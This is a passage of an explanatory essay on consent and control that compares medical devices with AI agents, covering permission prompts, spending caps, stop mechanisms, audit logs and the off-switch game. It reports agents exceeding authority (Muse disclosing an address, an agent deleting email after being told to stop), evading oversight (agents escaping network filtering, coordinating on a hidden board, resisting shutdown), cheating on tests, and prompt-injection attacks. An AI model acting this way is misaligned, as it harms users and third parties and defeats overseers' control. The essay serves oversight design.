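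Asking for consent to every update would not work either, because people would soon tap "accept" without reading. Notice is enough for a repair that makes the device do what the patient already agreed to, such as a correction to the faulty glucose-trend calculation in the Mobi pump. The patient should have to agree again if an update does any of the following:

- responds to a new signal or treats a new condition
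- widens the operating limits or adds a serious risk
- acts in situations where the device used to ask
- removes or weakens an override
- sends the patient's data to new recipients or uses it for a new purpose

An update that let the 2023 version of Tidepool Loop deliver correction doses without asking might improve glucose control, but not responding would then count as permission for a dose, when it used to count as refusal. Similarly, a patient whose Medtronic implant gains adaptive stimulation through new software is accepting a different treatment and should be able to return to the old one.

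A patient who refuses an update needs a safe alternative. The manufacturer could support the old version for a time, though not forever if it has a security flaw. A pump user can eventually switch to another pump, but changing an implant takes surgery.

In an emergency, a manufacturer may have to act before everyone has agreed. Tandem told Mobi users to turn off Control-IQ+, which stopped the automation but not their programmed insulin. Reducing what a device may do on its own is easier to justify than expanding it, if the fallback mode is safe. Patients still need to know about the change at once, because they have to do more themselves.

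An implant recall often gives the patient a new decision to make. Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis ICD wires in 2007 because they were prone to breaking. Many patients whose wires still worked kept them, since removing a wire from the heart carries its own risks. Their original consent did not cover this choice, because nobody had known about the defect.

A manufacturer can also stop supporting a device. Second Sight, an American company, made a retinal implant that gave some blind people limited vision. It stopped making the implant in 2019 and nearly went out of business the next year, leaving more than 350 users without reliable repairs or replacement parts. In Australia, a woman who wanted to keep an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures had to have it removed after its manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money.

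Her case is the reverse of the 78-year-old's, because the treatment ended while she still consented to it. The right to refuse treatment does not oblige a company to stay in business, but patients can ask before the operation who will supply parts and who will pay for removal if the company fails. Regulators could require manufacturers to set aside money for this and to deposit the software and technical documents with a third party, so another company could keep the implants working.

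## Authorising an AI agent whose user cannot check each action

An insulin pump user gives standing consent to doses of one drug, while people with personal AI agents now give it for email, shopping and much else that their online accounts allow. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working while the user is away, though it asks for approval before sensitive actions.

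Agents can also handle much longer tasks than before. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Newer models can manage longer tasks. METR measures task length by how long a person would take, not how long the agent runs.

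Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reports that Muse accepted a stranger's offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived late at night, within a day of Robb handing over the sale, all without his knowledge. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, says it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorisation that Robb had already given. If Robb had authorised these actions, he had consented to something he did not understand, as many ICD patients do.

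### How well people check what they approve

The obvious safeguard is to ask the user before each action. Most of the evidence on this comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

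In a controlled test, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Human review added almost nothing in this test, since the testers refused only 6 commands that the check would have allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%). However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and testers who were not working on their own projects had less reason to be careful.

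People seem to review an agent's requests better when the question is about what they want. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan describes a result that the user can judge, while a command may not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' file-access problems, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

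One condition for a useful veto is that the user's answer gives the device information it lacks. An AI agent's user can meet this condition when asked whether they want a coat, but often can't when asked to approve a script, because they don't know what it will delete.

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Experienced users apparently approve less beforehand and step in more often when something goes wrong. That works for a programmer watching the screen, but nobody is there to interrupt an agent that shops overnight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how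 closely people monitor an agent also depends on how much time they have and how tired they are.

### What happens when users write the rules

Users can also decide beforehand which kinds of action to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. In one group, every action needed the user's approval. In the second, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. In the third, users set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

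| | Approve every action | AI model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approved $12 travel insurance nobody had requested | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved a $25 lounge pass nobody had requested | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Approved any of the seven unrequested actions, when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group that set its own rules did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions rather than giving standing consent, and they then approved most of what the agent proposed.

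It isn't clear why this group approved more. People who chose "never" saw no requests, so those still being asked may have been more permissive. But that can't explain the difference in purchases, because 31 of the 35 chose "ask" for spending. Perhaps setting rules made people feel already protected. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

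Even in the most careful group, about a third of people approved each unrequested purchase. That group still did much better than the testers who saw a dangerous command. The tasks were very different, but Yan's requests were few and described each action, amount and recipient in plain language.

### Automatic checks in place of prompts

Anthropic has largely stopped relying on prompts. In August 2026, it made the automated check, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, and in late October it began extending this to most Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an early version worked:

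1. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, went ahead without review.
2. A second AI model reviewed the rest. It saw the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent could not talk it into approving something.
3. A quick first pass flagged anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsidered only those actions.
4. If the check blocked an action, the agent looked for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it had to go back to the user.

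This version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and because that is only about nine cases, the true rate is uncertain. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the check treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history.

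Insulin limits avoid this problem because they are numbers. A program can compare 1.3 units with a cap of 0.5 without interpreting what the patient meant.

Automatic review can also mislead users about how much control they have. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", but it sometimes approved actions itself, including creating an email draft. The surgical team with the misplaced ICD magnet had a similar false sense of control.

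### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes five levels, each named after the user's role:

- **Operator:** the user does the planning, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator:** both plan and carry out parts of the task, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads but regularly asks for the user's advice and preferences.
- **Approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or before a consequential action.
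- **Observer:** the user can watch and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

The essay treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is or how many tools it has. An ICD shows why this distinction is useful. It can deliver only a few treatments, but it does so without involving the patient, who doesn't have the off-switch.

A single level for a whole agent is too coarse for setting permissions, though. A user of the 2023 version of Tidepool Loop, for example, was an observer for basal insulin and an approver for correction doses. The approver level also doesn't specify what the agent should do if the user never answers.

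The essay also suggests "autonomy certificates". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these would require renewal, much as a patient should have to agree again when an update widens a device's operating limits. A user could learn from a certificate how often an agent will consult them, but not whether it will buy the right things.

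### Credentials that a user can limit and withdraw

An agent's powers also depend on how it accesses the user's accounts. Limiting that access is also difficult with human assistants. *gpt agent is standing by* quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who found that few existing arrangements support "intermediate permissions", so an assistant could do either almost anything in her name or nothing useful.

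OAuth, a widely used standard for connecting apps to accounts, offers something in between. The account provider gives the app a token, a digital key that lists what the app may do. A token might let an agent read a calendar but not send email. The token can expire, and the user can cancel it without changing the password. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues propose adding one token that identifies the agent and another that records what the user has delegated to it, so that a website can tell the agent from its user. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025) applies a similar idea to shopping. The user digitally signs a "mandate" that can state what the agent may buy and at what price, and the seller can verify it.

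A password offers none of these limits. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. Unless OpenAI's safeguards stop it, an agent signed in this way can do almost anything the user could do on the site. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval, but a limit on one route does little to protect the user if the agent can take another. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's agent mode could reach Gmail through a remote browser without the permission that ChatGPT needed elsewhere.

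Withdrawing access can be harder than granting it. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those did so only between sessions. Commercial agents were generally better at this, but Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, offered no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder from an old session. Revoking access also can't take back information the agent has already obtained. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the account's whole transaction history within seconds.

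### A specification for a purchasing agent

The example below is an agent that shops for one person with a budget of $500 a month. Its limits are based on four designs from medical devices, and the exact amounts are illustrative.

- **A cap per action.** The agent may spend up to $40 on one purchase without telling the user beforehand.
- **A cap on total commitments.** The agent may commit no more than $500 a month, including orders that sellers have not charged for yet. Of this, it may commit at most $150 in any seven days without an explicit yes.
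- **Permissions that expire.** The agent's authority to spend ends with the month unless the user renews it. A yes to a particular purchase covers one order from one seller, up to the stated price, for 24 hours.
- **A veto period.** Before some purchases of $40 to $100, the agent tells the user and waits 12 hours.

The agent should not enforce these limits itself. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. GlucOS, the experimental insulin system, puts its dose limit in a short program separate from the dosing algorithm. Similarly, a purchasing agent could be set up to pay only with a dedicated card number, with a program it cannot change accepting or declining each order.

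That program has to count orders as soon as the agent places them, just as a pump counts insulin on board. Many shops charge only when they dispatch the goods. Suppose the card statement shows $260 and the agent has placed another $170 of orders. The amount left is

500 − 260 − 170 = $70.

The user has asked for a pair of shoes that cost $90. An agent that relied only on the statement would calculate that $240 was left and buy them, bringing the month's total to $520. It could then keep ordering until the charges appeared. The program should therefore set the money aside before the order goes out, and release it only if the seller confirms a cancellation. It should count refunds only once they arrive, and count a subscription for its whole minimum term, so $15 a month for a year uses up $180 at once. If the connection fails during an order, the agent should check whether it went through before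 trying again, because a repeated order, like a repeated bolus, may double the amount.

| Action | What the agent does | If the user doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a requested item for up to $40 from a familiar seller | Buys it and reports it | Permitted |
| Buy a requested, refundable item for $40–100 from a familiar seller | Announces it and waits 12 hours | Permitted |
| Buy any other requested item | Asks | Forbidden |
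| Buy something the user did not request | Suggests it in a weekly summary | Forbidden |
| Start a subscription | Asks | Forbidden |
| Cancel an order after the seller raises the price | Cancels it and reports it | Permitted |
| Give a private individual the user's address or arrange a meeting | Asks, naming the person | Forbidden |

A defibrillator has to treat an unconscious patient's silence as permission for a shock, but a shopper's silence is much less informative, because the shopper may be content, asleep or unaware of the message. A delayed purchase also seldom does serious harm, so the agent should usually not buy without a reply. The exception for mid-priced items, where silence counts as permission, keeps the number of questions down and is reasonable because the user has asked for the item and can return it. If the user has not responded to anything for a week, though, the agent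 should stop treating silence as permission even for these items. Someone who relies on the agent for something urgent, such as repeat orders of medicine, could authorise those orders separately for a longer period.

Suppose the agent makes 18 purchases in a month: 14 at $15, three at $60 and one at $110, for a total of $500. If the user requested every item, all the sellers are familiar and the three $60 purchases are refundable, the user gets three announcements and one question. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action received 18 requests in one simulated day.

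The $12 insurance and the $25 lounge pass from that study would both fall under a $40 cap. Only the rule against unrequested purchases would stop them. Applying that rule means judging what the user asked for, and Anthropic's check made most of its mistakes on that judgement. If the judgement fails, the weekly limit ensures that the agent can spend at most $150 before the user gets the next weekly summary. Without that limit, a faulty agent could spend the whole $500 in 13 orders within minutes.

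### An agent can do far more than a pump

A pump has one actuator, and researchers have studied how the body responds to insulin, so engineers can simulate what a wrong dose would do. But nobody can list everything an agent with a web browser might do. Spending caps still work if the agent has no other way to pay, because money, like insulin, is a single quantity that a simple program can count. If the user's ordinary card is saved on a shop's website, the agent could use it and the program would not count the purchase. Expiry also works for agents, as long as it applies to every credential the agent holds.

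Rules about kinds of action are less dependable. Yan built a program in which a language model sorted agents' tools into categories such as spending and deleting. When a simulated user forbade a category, the program failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and blocked 4% of the tools outside it. Yan does not consider the program reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. It is safer to list what the agent may do and refuse everything else, as the FDA recommends for connected devices, but this makes the agent less useful.

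The veto period remains practical if designers reserve it for actions that are hard to undo. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions, about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would announce about four of them, which a user could realistically consider, unlike all 500. However, the 0.8% figure relies on an AI model's classification of the actions. Nearly half of the actions were also in software engineering, so the share could be higher for a shopping agent.

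### Some of what an agent reads is meant to mislead it

A glucose sensor can be wrong, but normally nobody is falsifying its readings on purpose. An AI agent reads web pages and emails from strangers, who can plant instructions in the text. This attack is known as prompt injection. For example, a product page might contain a hidden instruction to buy a gift card and send the code to the attacker.

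Defences against this have improved. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its Codex programming agent with automatic review. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated its review system shortly afterwards. A real attacker could study the current version and keep trying.

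The spending caps and expiry dates are the most reliable protections here because, like GlucOS's dose limit, they don't depend on trusting the algorithm. An attacker could still take $150 a week through small orders, for example by having the agent buy gift cards from a familiar shop, so the program should refuse all gift card purchases.

A veto period helps only if the announcement is accurate. A misled agent might describe a gift card as groceries, so the program that checks the order should write the announcement, using the seller's record of the item and price. Users should also be wary of approving many requests in quick succession. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that an agent with aims of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

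### Other people have not consented

An insulin pump's mistakes usually harm the wearer, who agreed to use it, but an AI agent's mistakes often affect people other than its user. The buyer who waited outside Robb's house had not agreed to deal with Muse, and Robb could not have consented for him.

A spending cap would not have helped, since Robb was selling something. The table's rule about addresses would have made Muse ask first, but it protects the buyer only if the user considers the buyer when answering. Preventing the false message requires a separate rule that the agent may not say where the user is unless the user has confirmed it. The agent should also tell people they are dealing with an AI. The wearable defibrillator is a precedent, since it plays a recorded voice to warn bystanders before a shock. A buyer who knew an agent had arranged the sale could have asked to hear from Robb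 before setting out.

Returns can also cost other people money. The specification treats a refundable purchase as low-risk because the user can get the money back, but the seller may have to pay for the return. A limit on the number of returns would discourage an agent from ordering three coats so that the user can keep one and return two.

An inbox also contains messages from friends and colleagues who never agreed to let an agent read them. Narrow credentials, if the email provider offers them, protect these people in a way that the veto period and spending caps do not. A shopping agent that can open only order confirmations cannot pass on what a friend wrote about an illness, even if a hostile web page contains instructions to do so.

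## Stopping an AI agent, undoing its actions and auditing them

Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do, but a user who sees it making a mistake still has to stop it. Stopping an insulin pump means stopping one motor, but an agent may have work running on several computers, and some of it can continue after the agent has stopped.

A stop for an agent has to do four things:

- Halt new actions. All the agent's requests should pass through a separate program, or gateway, that can refuse them. The stop then works whether or not the agent cooperates.
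- Revoke the agent's credentials. If its tokens stay valid, another copy of the agent, or a thief, can still use the user's accounts.
- Deal with unfinished work, including the work of any subordinate agents that the first one started.
- Leave a usable state, in which the user's accounts and files work and the user knows which steps the agent completed.

The last of these corresponds to a device's fallback mode. A pump that leaves automatic mode usually keeps delivering basal insulin. A shopping agent needs no such fallback, since the user loses little if it does nothing. But an agent that answers a company's customers provides a continuing service, so somebody has to decide beforehand who will take over if it is stopped. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites Carey and Everitt, who hold that shutting down an AI system should not itself cause harm, and that the system should keep people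 informed enough to know when to request a shutdown.

Helper agents are easy to miss when stopping an AI agent. Suppose the main agent gives each helper a token that lasts ten minutes and that only the main agent can renew. Once the main agent stops, a helper that never received the stop order loses its access within ten minutes, much as an OpenAPS basal command expires when the connection fails.

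### Half-finished work

Suppose a shop asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records to a new database while its website still uses the old one. The agent works in batches of 500, copying each batch and then deleting it from the old database. The owner presses stop after 12 batches. The new database has 6,000 records and the old one has 4,000, so the website can't find 60% of the customers. If the stop comes between copying and deleting, one batch is in both databases, and copying it again may create duplicates. If the stop also revokes the agent's credentials immediately, the agent can't put the records back.

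The agent could instead copy everything without touching the originals, check that the two databases match, and then switch the website over in a single step. If the owner stops it at any point before the switch, the shop carries on as before. OpenAPS similarly sets each temporary insulin rate to allow for the possibility that no further command will reach the pump.

Not every task can work this way, so users need two kinds of stop. An ordinary stop would block new work but allow a short list of clean-up steps, using narrow credentials that expire after a few minutes. An emergency stop would revoke all of the agent's access immediately, even if that left the clean-up undone. The emergency stop is better when the agent may be following an attacker's instructions, because the attacker could also use any time allowed for clean-up.

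Restarting can do harm too. In a write-up of a service disruption, OpenAI describes how a protective circuit breaker paused part of the system that assigns computers to its models. During the pause, other automated software kept queuing changes based on information that had gone out of date. When the circuit breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several model servers offline, disrupting service for about 30 minutes. This was ordinary automation, but an agent with a queue of orders or emails could fail the same way. After a stop, the gateway should discard the queue or recheck each item before sending it.

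### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of the company's own research models within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, includes the same commitment, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's ID. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

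The model's cooperation is therefore unnecessary, which is a strength, but the guarantee covers only the model's output. If the model has already sent another computer a command to delete 10,000 files, that computer may continue after the model's output stops. An agent that acts every two seconds could also take 17 more actions in 35 seconds.

Control Room also stops output from frontier research models if Control Room itself fails. An ICD needs the opposite design, because it has to keep working when the manufacturer's network is down. A research model that stops generating text seldom puts anyone in danger, so it makes sense to stop it when in doubt.

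An incident two months earlier shows how much of the delay can come before the halt order. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network filtering. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If staff had ordered a 35-second stop when they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have had access for about fifteen and a half minutes, nearly all of it before the order.

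US politicians disagree about who should control such a switch. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A rival Senate bill would let the companies decide. Stan also reports doubts that a switch would be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world and their developer may not control all of them.

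### What users can stop and undo

The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's research jobs. The company has separate arrangements for its public services, with simpler controls for users. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, a user could interrupt a task, take over the agent's browser or stop the task completely. A separate setting deleted the browsing data and logged the agent out of every website. That setting matters because a user who only stops the task may leave the agent signed in.

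Some agents can also undo their work. Anthropic added checkpoints to its programming agent, Claude Code, in September 2025. The agent saves the state of the code before each change, and the user can return to an earlier version. At launch, checkpoints covered only edits the agent made with its own editing tools, so they could not restore a file the agent had deleted by running a command. Anthropic recommended using them alongside ordinary version control.

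Outside a code folder, undoing often depends on other people:

| What the agent did | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a shared document | Restore the earlier version | Colleagues lose any changes they made since |
| Ordered a coat | Cancel or return it | Postage, and the seller's costs |
| Took out a subscription | Cancel it | Payments for the minimum term |
| Sent an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first one |
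| Gave a stranger the user's address | Nothing works | The stranger still knows it |

Before it acts, the agent should save whatever it will need to undo the action, such as the old version of the document or the deadline for cancelling the order. There is nothing useful to save for the actions in the last two rows, so a veto period should come before them.

A monitor can pause an agent before the user notices anything wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company tried internally. After the model took unwanted actions, OpenAI suspended access and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work as well as single steps. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who inspects what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. This is a good handover because the user gets a record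 of the work with the alert. Its success depends on how often the alarms are false, because users who have dismissed many may resume the session without looking, like pump users who restart after a blockage alarm without checking the tubing.

### When the agent can foresee the override

An ICD's software does not predict that anyone will use a magnet to override it, and could not prevent them from doing so. Every override on today's devices benefits from these same limits in the software. For example, a patient who pauses an insulin pump need not worry that the algorithm gave a larger dose beforehand because it predicted the pause.

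The largest difference between the devices and a capable AI agent is that the agent may have a reason to avoid being stopped. It plans with some model of its surroundings, which may include its user's habits and the stop button, and if it is stopped it can't complete its task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For example, an agent that expected its user to cancel an order could place it before she woke up.

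*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that some current models do not always stop when told to, and that others obey fake stop requests. A stop order should therefore carry proof of who sent it, and something other than the model should enforce it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason of its own to leave its off switch alone. In the model, the agent aims to do what is best for its user but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; propose the action and wait for the user to allow it or switch the agent off; or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

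Suppose an agent is deciding whether to cancel its user's old phone contract. The user knows whether she still needs the number, but the agent is unsure. It estimates an 80% chance that cancelling is worth 10 to her, because she has stopped using the phone, and a 20% chance that it is worth −30, because her bank sends security codes to that number.

- Acting at once is worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 2.
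- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Asking is worth (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8, because she will stop the agent if cancelling would hurt her.

The agent's incentive to leave the switch working is the value of asking minus the value of the best alternative, or 8 − 2 = 6. The agent gains by waiting because her decision gives it information about what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, the agent would learn nothing and have no such incentive.

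Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user always chooses correctly, the agent never does worse by waiting for her decision. It does strictly better whenever it thinks the action might be either good or bad for her. The benefit of waiting disappears as the agent becomes certain, and waiting can make the outcome worse if the user makes mistakes. The next table assumes that she is equally likely to answer wrongly whether cancelling is good or bad.

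| Agent's confidence that cancelling is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking if she never errs | Error rate above which the agent should not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 98% | 9.2 | 9.8 | 6% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 98% confidence, asking is worth 9.8 × (1 − e) − 0.6 × e, where e is the user's error rate. Once e passes 5.8%, this falls below 9.2, the value of acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the more forgiving assumption that people err mostly when little is at stake, but certainty and human error together still weaken the incentive to ask. They accept that ignoring the user is sometimes right. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

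The wearable defibrillator's veto involves a similar calculation, but the device's designers make it once, using data from many patients. In the off-switch game, the agent makes the calculation each time from its own assessment of the user, so an agent that overrates itself or underrates the user will conclude that it doesn't need to ask.

### Objections to the game

Several critics accept the mathematics but question how often its assumptions hold. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about the agent's beliefs and human error typically unrealistic, and works out what the agent would do under any other assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning that an agent too sure of what an irrational person wants has less reason to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a limit that the game's inventors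 also raised. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, get the information that way and then decide. In the example, it could search the user's email for messages from her bank.

The game also assumes that the user knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an agent has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code suits the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth zero:

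| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average value of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the agent runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. So even an agent that has the same goals as its perfectly rational user can have a reason to bypass her.

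The agent could solve this by telling her which code it has. She would then run the code only when it matched her computer, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2, and the agent could always wait for her decision. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the agent can communicate everything it has observed. Communicating only part of it is less reliable and can even mean that the agent defers less under the best strategy. An agent that has read 400 web pages can't pass all of them on, so an approval request will usually leave something out.

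Asking must also have no downside, an assumption that Garber and colleagues keep but that is doubtful for users who already get too many approval prompts. The agent must also want what is best for its user, because an agent that only wants an empty inbox learns nothing useful from the user's objections. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls giving an agent this goal a difficult open problem.

Other researchers have tried to make agents accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and so would not give anything up to avoid being stopped. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this can reduce performance and does not guarantee that people can correct the agent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the user's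 preference about shutdown separate from her preferences about the task. This resembles an emergency stop on a machine, which an operator may press even when the work is going well.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the problem is as hard as these proposals imply. One of the theorems he examines assumes that an agent cares only about what happens after its shutdown button is or isn't pressed, and not about whether anyone has interfered with the button. Agents don't have to be like that. His dog, for example, would rather keep the unpleasant thing it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Thorstad also argues that the right response to a stop request depends on the circumstances, and that some technical solutions greatly reduce performance.

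A stop that works from outside the agent avoids much of this dispute. If a shopping agent can pay only with one card, cancelling the card stops its purchases whatever the agent's goals are. Such a stop becomes less reliable as an agent gains more ways to act, because the user may not know about all of them, and the agent's goals then matter much more.

### A log the agent cannot edit

After stopping an agent, the user has to find out what it did. The federal rule on insulin controllers' logs is a good starting point. An agent's log needs a few more entries:

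| Entry | Device equivalent | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction and the limits then in force | Settings and user inputs | What the user authorised |
| Each web page, email or file the agent read | Sensor readings | Whether a planted instruction misled it |
| Each action requested, and by which agent | Commands | Whether a subordinate agent caused the problem |
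| Who or what allowed the action | None | Whether the user, a rule or an automatic check decided |
| The other system's reply, such as an order number | Pump confirmations | Whether the action took place |
| Messages between agents | None | How a mistake or instruction spread |
| Tokens issued and revoked, and connections lost | Connections gained and lost | What the agent could still reach |
| Stop orders, and the last action after each | Mode changes | How long the stop really took |

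The gateway should write these entries on a computer the agent can't change, and record each request before passing it on. If the log stops working, the gateway should hold back every request except those for the agreed clean-up steps. The agent's own explanations are worth keeping, labelled as the agent's.

Messages between agents are on the list because of an incident at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's agents worked together for months through a message board its employees did not know about, and then hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that paying close attention to agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

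An agent's own account can't replace such a log, because AI models have sometimes cheated in tests. An agent that has cheated on a task may well report it as finished, and a user who has only that report can't tell whether the agent cheated.

Suppose the agent in the migration example reports that it has copied and checked all 10,000 records. The log shows 20 commands to copy 500 records each, but only 19 confirmations from the new database and no command comparing the two databases. The shop has evidence that 9,500 records were copied, but none that the agent checked them. The owner can discover this in a minute, before deleting the old database.

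### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. An agent that does such work would have to comply, but one that only buys its user's groceries ordinarily would not.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This requires more than a guarantee that the model's output will halt. A recruitment agent would hardly be in a safe state if it stopped after rejecting half the applicants and no one could find or reverse those rejections.

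Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can trace risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and the organisations using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The US rule for insulin controllers lists the events to record, but the Act doesn't do this for most high-risk systems. A company could therefore record every action but leave out who approved it, which is often what an investigator most needs to know.

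These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until those dates, companies may deploy high-risk agents without meeting either article, though data protection law and other rules still apply.

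### Identifiers, logs and privacy

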